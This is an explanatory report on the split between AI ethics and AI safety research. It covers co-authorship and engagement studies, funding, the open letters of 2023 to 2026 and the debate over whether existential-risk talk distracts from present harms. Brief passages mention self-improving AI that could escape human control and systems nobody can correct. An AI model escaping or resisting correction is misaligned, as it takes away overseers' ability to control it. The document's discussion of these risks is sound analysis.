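The table has no row for mixed authors, although they make up 51% of the network. If they formed a third group with its own links, the overall figure would have to be lower than 83.1%. The calculation can't have left them out either, because homophily would then be 100%. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a paper, since that paper would need to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms. The calculation must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, presumably whichever supplied more of their keywords. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83% as links between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but many of those authors must have worked on both.

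Homophily of 83% is well above the roughly 50% that random mixing would produce. The network has 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors, or 55% and 45% of the two groups combined. If people chose co-authors without regard to group, about 30% of links would join two safety authors (0.55 × 0.55) and about 20% would join two ethics authors (0.45 × 0.45), which gives a homophily of about 50%. Sorting the mixed authors barely changes this, since the links in the table also divide about 55 to 45 between the sides. Cross-links are therefore about a third as common as they would be under random mixing.

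Some of that gap comes from how the study labels people. If five researchers write a paper on biased hiring, they create ten co-author links, and all five acquire the paper's ethics keywords. If each has only one other paper, half the evidence about their field comes from the paper that links them. Co-authors will therefore tend to have the same label even if they chose each other without regard to field.

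Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels. That test does not solve the problem, because shuffling separates each label from the papers that produced it. A fairer comparison would reassign the co-authors first and then label everyone by their new papers. Its baseline would be above 50%, so the difference between 50% and 83% overstates the researchers' preference for their own side.

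### How fragile the bridges are

Another widely repeated result is that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Roytburg and Miller state this in their abstract and kept it in the version published in July 2026, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They paired safety authors with ethics authors and traced the shortest chain of co-authors joining each pair. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of those chains.

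This concentration has little to do with the divide. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the best-connected 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains. A few people in the network have so many co-authors that they would connect almost any two groups, however defined.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the 100 best-connected authors. Chains between the fields survived, and 82% of them ran through the top 5%. The share running through the top 1%, about 46 people, fell to zero, most likely because all of them were among the 100 removed. The share also fell to zero with shuffled labels. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, mistakenly took the zero to mean that the communities became completely disconnected.

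The number of steps between authors is better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors but only 15.0% for two ethics authors, so ethics authors are slightly harder to reach from one another than from the safety side. AI safety looks like a fairly close network, and AI ethics like a looser collection of groups, some of which are as far from each other as they are from AI safety.

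### Silence and refusal

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers in AI ethics and AI safety write about each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the two. The ethics half consists of everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018. The safety half combines peer-reviewed papers with preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so it includes work missing from the conference records.

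A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines both fields' ideas in one framework. A score of 3 or more counts as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The counts exclude 19 papers without available full text.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
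|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

In coexistence, each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other without discussing their disagreements. A joint project might assign fairness to one team and alignment to another without examining how their work interacts. In bridging papers, researchers address the disagreements and look for problems to solve together. In confronting papers, one side tries to discredit the other's approach, for example by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI systems overestimate how well those systems work.

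Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never do. Someone who proves a theorem about bail scores has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, and the paper will get the same score whether its author refuses to think about the subject or reads about it often. The 95.4% is a good measure of how specialised the papers are, but it doesn't show how many researchers are deliberately refusing to engage.

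The scores for the rarer modes are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers to check the model. Their agreement with it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so these higher figures are not an independent check.

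With that caution, researchers in the two fields engage with each other differently. Ethics papers account for 26 of the 32 confrontations, while safety papers account for 38 of the 59 bridging papers and about two-thirds of the coexisting ones. AI safety researchers are more likely to mention the other field, though usually only in passing.

### The problems they share

Despite the silence, the two fields work on many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. They found several overlaps besides the common interest in learning what people value:

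- Both fields try to explain opaque models, but for different purposes. Ethics papers tend to ask whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation they can act on, while safety papers more often examine a model's internal workings in order to monitor or control it.
- Both worry that benchmarks do not measure what people take them to measure.
- Both study what happens when a model meets data unlike its training data. In ethics papers the concern is usually that the model becomes less fair, and in safety papers that it becomes less reliable.

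- Both study misuse, weak governance and poor records of where training data came from.

One person did this sorting from titles and abstracts, without an independent check, so the exact shares matter less than the general pattern.

The papers that engage with the other field mostly do so over values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging or confronting papers do. But engineering choices can also bring the two fields' aims into conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A developer with separate safety and fairness teams could easily miss this, since each team's own test results might improve.

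Some subjects are studied almost entirely by one community. Participatory methods, in which researchers design or assess systems together with the people concerned, are nearly absent from the safety papers. Most research on how to involve people in AI therefore comes from the fairness community, which worries less about losing control of it. Anyone who wanted to give the public a say in training an advanced model would have to borrow methods developed for quite different decisions.

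### Whom fairness research describes

AI ethics researchers have examined their field's membership and habits more closely than AI safety researchers have examined theirs. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the 416 papers published at FAccT from 2018 to 2022 and analysed the 128 that used data about people and made clear which countries those people came from. In 84% of these papers, all the people were from Western countries, and in 63%, all were from the United States. Only nine papers used data solely about people from non-Western countries.

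The 128 papers came from researchers in 20 countries, but for three-quarters of the papers the whole team worked in one country. One reason so much of the data is American is that researchers keep using the same datasets. Seventy per cent of the papers used only existing data, and 21 papers used the COMPAS records from Broward County. Relying on American data may not matter much if someone only wants to test a formula, but it matters more if a government in India or Brazil uses the results as a guide to which groups its own systems might harm.

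*The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, gives the broadest count of authors' nationalities. It defines "AI safety" widely enough to include work on fairness and gender bias, so it covers both communities. Of about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, 40% had American authors, 19% had European authors and 12% had Chinese authors. Among the most cited tenth, the American share rises to 58% and the Chinese share to 20%. The count omits articles without an English title or abstract, so it probably understates Chinese work.

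Less is known about the authors' disciplines and politics. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed 918 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Three-quarters reported expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts; some reported both. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

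A response rate of 6.5% is too low to estimate proportions for the whole community, since people who cared most about the conference's direction were probably more likely to answer. The absence of conservatives is still informative, because if one in ten of the people inclined to reply had been conservative, the chance of finding none among 54 would be about 0.3%. The community advises on what is fair to everyone, but it seems to have very few conservative members.

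Papers about fairness also often say little about the people whom unfairness harms. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read 526 papers published at FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2021. They found that 40% did not mention how a system affects particular people or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only briefly. The share that discussed the subject substantially rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

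In many of the papers that used COMPAS, researchers tried to make its predictions fairer without asking why police arrest some people more than others, or whether better scores would help the people they describe. Birhane and colleagues think research should start from such people's experience, and their scoring of papers reflects that view. A general proof about risk scores could score poorly by their standard and still help a defendant's lawyer. But their findings show that a research community can be devoted to fairness without affected people's concerns shaping its work.

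### Company money in AI ethics

Companies have considerable influence on FAccT. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) report in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI, as well as several charitable foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies. The executive committee had nobody from a civil rights or activist group.

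Their main example is a paper that FAccT accepted in 2021. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, let a university team examine its product. The software compares applicants' test answers with those of an employer's successful staff. The team reported that the product met an American guideline, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

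Pymetrics paid the university team to audit its software and set the limits of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and the first author sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The published version disclosed the funding and the limits, but reviewers did not see the authors' names. The company later advertised its software as "independently audited".

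None of this proves that the result was wrong. Young and colleagues suspect that a negative result would never have been submitted, but one paper isn't enough to confirm that or rule it out. They have stronger evidence from medicine, where reviews of many drug trials have found that trials paid for by a company tend to favour its products. Even honest company-funded studies can mislead as a group if the company chooses the questions and unfavourable answers go unpublished. Here, the company's criteria left out Narayanan's question of whether such scores predict job performance. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, which help readers spot such arrangements but don't change who chooses the questions.

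### How AI safety built its own field

AI safety developed largely outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* uses an imaginary student to illustrate how people enter the field. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from people with the same concerns and eventually builds language models at a technology company, reading safety papers on the community's web forums in the evenings. Community members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach places where few people have heard of the forums.

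That study comes from outside the community and is critical of it. It appeared in a journal issue whose editors regard shaping how people talk about the AI industry as a form of power, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* explains. But Transformer, a publication with close financial ties to AI safety, gives a similar account. Its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, company staff and grant-makers are often friends or former colleagues.

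Much of the money for AI safety research comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy and closely tied to effective altruism. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, and bradleclerc estimates that it supplied about 60% of all outside funding for AI safety research in 2024. AI companies also employ many safety researchers directly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering.

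Much AI safety research is never presented at a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for someone studying the newest models. People who expect human-level AI within a few years are reluctant to wait for peer review. Posting work online gets quick responses from knowledgeable readers, but most of them already share the author's assumptions. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering methods already known in language processing.

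AI ethics has traditionally relied on universities, governments and many smaller foundations. According to bradleclerc, that changed in October 2025, when ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. At about $100 million a year, it is similar in scale to Coefficient Giving's spending on AI, though it will fund much besides research on algorithmic fairness.

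Bradleclerc argues that these separate sources of money keep the communities apart. For example, a researcher might want to use AI safety's methods for examining the inside of a model to find out how it represents race. A safety funder may regard the subject as outside its programme, and a foundation concerned with justice may have nobody who can assess the method. This could explain why so few people work in both communities. But funders could also be supporting interests that researchers already had. One way to find out would be to check whether researchers who change funders also change co-authors.

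### What co-authorship leaves out

Writing a paper together is only one way for researchers to collaborate, and a demanding one. A safety researcher may read a fairness paper, adopt its method and cite it without creating a link in Roytburg and Miller's network. The meeting between safety and fairness researchers that Lazar helped to organise in 2023 would add links only if some of the participants later published together. The network also does not show why two people have not published together. They may dislike each other's politics, work on different problems or never have met.

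The network also combines six years of papers into a single period, so it cannot show whether the communities moved apart after the public quarrels of 2023. It leaves out the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the set, many of them presumably newcomers who might have changed the pattern. It is also not compared with neighbouring fields. If researchers in computer vision and language processing are just as separate, 83% would look like ordinary specialisation, and the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe would need other evidence.

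Most participants in the two debates do not write papers. A former defendant might explain to a researcher why people miss court dates, and the explanation might change the whole study. Unless the researcher makes the defendant an author, the publication record will show only researchers working with one another.

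## How the dispute is argued in open letters, editorials and the news

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety rarely discuss each other's work in their papers, but since 2023 they have argued in public, often through short statements that others can sign. These are the four main statements.

| Date | Organiser | What the signatories wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models | 31,810 |
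| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Recognition of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until science and the public support it | 134,015 |
| November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Rejection of one company's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Over 1,000 in six days |

The Future of Life Institute displays both its totals beside the text of its 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The science magazine Undark reports hundreds of co-signers for May 2023, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the figure for November 2026.

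### The pause letter and its critics

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which Fortune (2023) ranked among the most vocal campaigners for regulating AI. Its letter called on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing compliance. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

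The institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, as evidence in its footnotes. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, rejected the campaign in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published three days after the letter. They welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, which they had made themselves. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines. They also complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

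That last complaint goes too far. The letter's early questions include whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and the watermarks and liability it proposes are remedies for present harms. But it does not mention discrimination, or the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems' outputs. AI now competes with experts in many fields, so the reply's description of "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary looks outdated. Its point that builders are accountable for what they build still holds, because it doesn't depend on how capable the systems are.

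Both sides wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions, but they disagreed about who should. The institute looked mainly to independent experts and governments. Gebru and colleagues wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics either, because many depend on Silicon Valley's money.

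Other objections concerned the letter's wording and the institute's funding. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who wrote the reply, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also quotes her as saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. A donor's interests are a reason to read a proposal carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

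### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, avoided the problem of wording by keeping its *Statement on AI Risk* to a single sentence of 22 words. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared it.

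The sentence called for neither a pause nor a law, so people building the technology could sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. Of the 50 signatories the center displays most prominently, 21 held posts at technology companies. The other 29 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of how the two communities engage with each other.

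Critics found it odd that executives warned of extinction while they kept building AI. The executives may have been sincere and thought that their rivals would build the systems anyway, or they may have liked being seen as responsible. Signing required no sacrifice, so it is equally consistent with both explanations. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, named misuse, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that governments had to deal with at the same time as the risk of extinction.

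The sentence soon reached politicians. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023.

### A ban, and a quarrel with one company

In a new statement in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. It wanted the ban to stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Meghan, Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, religious leaders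 and five Nobel laureates also signed.

Requiring public buy-in would, at least on paper, give ordinary people a veto, which neither of the 2023 texts did. But the statement doesn't specify how buy-in would be established. If an opinion poll were enough, the public would be on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, and whoever interpreted the poll would decide what it meant. A binding vote would put people much higher on the ladder, but no existing institution could hold one for the whole world.

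On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety shifted its focus from the industry to that company with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Signatories say that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the center's supporting charges that Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

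This is a reversal from 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, both signed the center's sentence on extinction. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for companies concerned with safety to be among the leaders. Whether that answers the charge of hypocrisy depends on whether Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful or speeds them up, and a list of signatories cannot show which. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion.

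The signatories hold opposing views on AI. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on algorithmic fairness, also signed, as did Émile Torres, who campaigns against the philosophies behind much of AI safety. Another signatory, the psychologist Steven Pinker, had in 2019 dismissed the fear of a doomsday computer with the advice "don't build one".

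The wording helps explain how they could all agree. The sentence about losing control reports Anthropic's own warning, so someone who thinks the warning is nonsense can still object to a company that issues it and carries on. The text also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can take to mean rules that burden smaller competitors and a safety campaigner can take to mean rules that are too weak. Hendrycks acknowledged that members of the coalition disagree on almost everything. Their shared opposition to Anthropic doesn't show that they agree on what is wrong or would support the same law.

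### What a signature measures

A count of signatures shows how many people heard about a statement, agreed with it enough to be associated with it and took the trouble to sign, but not what share of those who heard about it signed. A statement collects 100,000 names whether ten million people hear of it and 1% sign or one million hear of it and 10% sign. The count also leaves out opponents, because nobody can sign against an open letter.

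Signature totals are also a poor basis for comparison. The 2025 statement has more than four times as many signatures as the 2023 letter, but it was much shorter and had royal support. Totals depend on when they are counted, too. According to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, about 430 people had signed the statement on Anthropic by the evening after its release, and the total more than doubled over the next five days.

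Some signatures are not real. The pause letter initially listed Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, though neither had signed it. The institute began verifying new names afterwards. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its 2023 signatories by email or personal contact. In 2025 people could also sign the superintelligence statement through a second website, Eko. The forum user plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, suspected that Eko checked names less strictly and that its signatures counted towards the total, but did not confirm this.

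It is hard to tell from a signature why someone signed an open letter. In 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked the first hundred signatories of the pause letter about their motives. Relatively few of those who answered were worried that AI would soon threaten humanity, although newspapers had often presented the letter as a warning of doom. Those who answered may differ from those who didn't, and early signatories may differ from the thousands who signed later. Still, the result fits the letter, which also gave people worried about jobs or propaganda reasons to sign. The institute warned in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its explanations did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

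A list of names is much better evidence that some researchers hold a view than that most do. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures on a one-sentence statement about extinction show that outsiders aren't the only people who worry about it. The reply by Gebru and colleagues needed only four names to show that researchers cited in support of a pause rejected the case for it.

### The distraction argument

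The distraction argument is the claim that focusing on existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early version of it in *Nature* in 2016. They argued that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use, and called for more study of how those systems affect the people around them.

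In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute reprints its two central points. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The institute's director, Amba Kak, told *Nature* that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

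These remarks appeared in editorials, interviews and blogs, where nobody has to spell out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from such sources. In their version, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
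- It lets companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

If discussion of existential risk has these effects, according to the argument, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would reduce work on present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from an organisation that proponents of the argument criticise.

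Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm, and they find no evidence that the alarm brought in the money. Their explanation is simpler, but the alarm could still have had a smaller effect of the kind that *Nature* described. Bristow and colleagues point out that a story about powerful, uncontrollable AI can have commercial value whether or not it is true. By 2026 even the Center for AI Safety was accusing a company of using a danger it warned about to sell its shares. If the accusation is right, the company profited from the warning, but that doesn't establish how much less investors would have paid without it.

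Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction is the reason. Tobacco and energy executives had similar access to politicians while playing down the dangers of their products. Of the 50 people on the extinction statement, 21 were from companies, so the industry had a large share of the most visible places, though not a majority. That count doesn't establish whether its share would have been smaller in a debate about bias.

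The evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future is more mixed than Swoboda and colleagues allow. They cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called the biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company that cares about its brand can't ignore present harms. They also cite former OpenAI employees' complaint that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which suggests it wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a firm can apologise for a faulty product and still write its long-term policies around other dangers, and Silva's finding that most company safety frameworks leave out discriminatory harm suggests that some firms do this.

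The examples involving politicians mostly go against the argument. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored smaller models that could do as much damage. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The British government did focus its 2023 summit on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits deal with warming before habitat loss. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because companies sell discriminatory software across borders too. All these examples date from 2024 or earlier, so they offer little evidence about later laws.

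Even if all four effects were real, efforts to address present harms would suffer only if attention to one problem reduced attention to the other. The available figures show little evidence of this. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that internet searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations had kept their funding. In Silva's count of conference papers, AI ethics kept its share while AI safety grew. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms.

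None of these figures shows what would have happened otherwise. AI became far more important to the public after 2022, and interest in its harms might have doubled if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may be real. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which is probably right for the broad claim about attention.

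### The critics' best case

The critics' argument is stronger when it is about a minister's time, the agenda of a two-day summit or the seats on an advisory board, all of which are scarce, than when it is about attention in general. If an organiser fills a board's seats with people who work on catastrophic risk, nobody else can have them, however much the public cares about bias. The numbers of searches and papers could stay steady despite this loss.

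Kak's complaint about who counts as an expert fits this version well. Defendants know things about bail that experts don't, but they have no such advantage on superintelligence. Changing the subject can therefore change who takes part in the debate, even if nobody intends to exclude anyone.

The critics also argue that present harms are more certain than future ones. An essay from the Oxford Internet Institute contrasts "long-term imagined risks" with harms that AI causes now, including the use of an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day to cool a medium-sized data centre. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that preparing for distant scenarios is impractical because the unknowns multiply so quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. On this view, money spent on a known harm will do some good, which is not certain of money spent on a speculative one.

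The final argument is about justice. Present harms fall mostly on people who already have little power, and those who are free to think about the far future tend not to be among them. Bristow and colleagues report a common charge that the elite worry about extinction because it is the one AI risk that would reach them as soon as everyone else. The charge is about motives, and a danger can be real even if the people who point it out are comfortable. But it is a reason to check whose problems a funder or government has left out.

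A researcher could fairly test the argument about scarce places by tracking particular agendas over time. For example, they could record the subjects and witnesses of parliamentary hearings on AI before and after the spring of 2023, and compare them with those of hearings on another new technology. If witnesses on discrimination lost places to witnesses on extinction, the critics would have a strong case.

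### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price wrote the most direct reply to *Nature*, first in July 2023 with the historian Matthew Connelly and then alone. The title of Price (2024), *Big bang, low bar*, summarizes a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Under this rule, anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction has to show that it is extremely unlikely, which is much more than anyone who wants it taken seriously has to show.

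Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected to the warning, the engineers' own managers overruled it, and the launch went ahead. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

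For AI, Price suggests the safety of commercial flight as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that is roughly one accident in ten million flights. A short calculation shows how demanding the rule is:

1. At the engineers' estimate, a shuttle launch had an expected toll of 7 × 1/100, or 0.07 deaths.
2. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. By this measure, a risk that meets the airline standard is still over 10,000 times as bad as a shuttle launch.
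3. To bring the expected toll down to 0.07, the chance of extinction would have to be about one in 114 billion.

Nobody could show that any new technology is that safe. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost everything, because someone can always imagine a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that it doesn't arise here because the probabilities AI researchers give are "very far from tiny". He also thinks rough and disputed estimates are normal in risk management. For example, the managers had to decide whether to launch without large trials of frozen seals.

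The reply is a good answer to the demand to stop talking, because *Nature*'s editors did not have the evidence to dismiss the concern with the confidence the stakes require. But the critics' main complaint was about how much time or money the risk deserves, and the rule does not settle that once people take the risk seriously.

The rule also depends on a false alarm doing fairly little harm. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts hospitals with criminal courts. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be well, because missing a real one is much worse. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting the innocent is so serious. Price treats extinction as the emergency room does a heart attack. The critics think a false alarm would do considerable harm by giving companies more power and leaving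 injustices in place. But that harm would have to be enormous to outweigh a substantial chance of extinction, so much depends on how likely the danger is.

Price thought that regulation had to deal with both kinds of risk and did not want people to choose between them. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan took the same view in a 2023 *Time* article, arguing in its title that AI poses "doomsday risks" but that this is no reason to stop talking about present harms.

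Some critics would address both algorithmic unfairness and long-term AI risk by reducing recklessness, greed, carelessness and poor regulation, which they consider the main sources of danger from AI. We already have good reasons to reduce these failings, they argue, so work on superintelligence adds little. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It is a useful reminder that an honest audit helps with both a biased bail score and a dangerous model. But someone still has to study how a catastrophe might happen to find out which failings could lead to one. A developer might also take every ordinary precaution and still build a system that nobody can correct.

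### Why two camps are a poor model

Newspapers usually described the 2023 dispute as having two sides. Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints about the other. People on the ethics side called those on the safety side an elite, socially narrow group that assigned probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and took a disproportionate share of money and influence. People on the safety side replied that their critics dismissed dangerous systems with insults such as "spicy autocorrect" rather than sound arguments. Some of these complaints are about evidence, but many are about manners and motives, which are much harder to settle.

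They found considerable agreement. People on both sides wanted stronger regulation, supported many of the same proposals, and thought that technology companies usually didn't take responsibility seriously. For example, the pause letter and the reply to it both called for watermarks or clear labels on synthetic media and for holding AI companies liable or accountable.

A single line from "ethics" to "safety" also leaves out the questions on which people differ, such as how soon AI will do most paid work, whether releasing models openly is dangerous, and whether anyone can still change the direction of the technology. A person's answer to one of these questions only weakly predicts their answers to the others. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) likewise treats critics of present harms as one of several groups, and compares the groups by the future they want, their view of today's society, the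 role they give to science and technology, and how much they think people can still influence events.

Soares, Verdon and Torres all signed the 2026 statement on Anthropic, which is hard to explain if the debate has only two camps. On a single spectrum, Soares and Verdon would sit at opposite ends, and Torres would oppose both. Such alliances are common in politics.

Bristow and colleagues worry that if people believe in two camps, opinions will sort into rival groups. Researchers may then stop admitting that the other side is right about anything, and each group will hear only its own members. They advise researchers to say so openly when they agree with opponents, since an unexpected ally is more persuasive than a familiar one. They also suggest testing disputed claims empirically, having different teams within one organisation work on different risks, and giving the public a say in some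 decisions about how companies design and train AI. These measures would not settle every dispute. Experiments cannot resolve, for example, whether future generations count as much as people now living.

### Which risks and voices reach the news

Headlines about the statements tend to lead with famous names. Reuters and *PC Gamer* named Musk in the headlines of articles about researchers who rejected the pause letter, and Bloomberg's headline on the superintelligence ban opens with Prince Harry. These are only a few examples, and larger studies give a more reliable picture.

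In 2018, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University published an analysis of 760 articles on AI that six British news outlets ran over eight months. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Reporters were relying heavily on companies long before the letters of 2023. This supports the view of Swoboda and colleagues that executives did not owe their prominence to talk of extinction, and *Nature*'s complaint that other people have trouble being heard.

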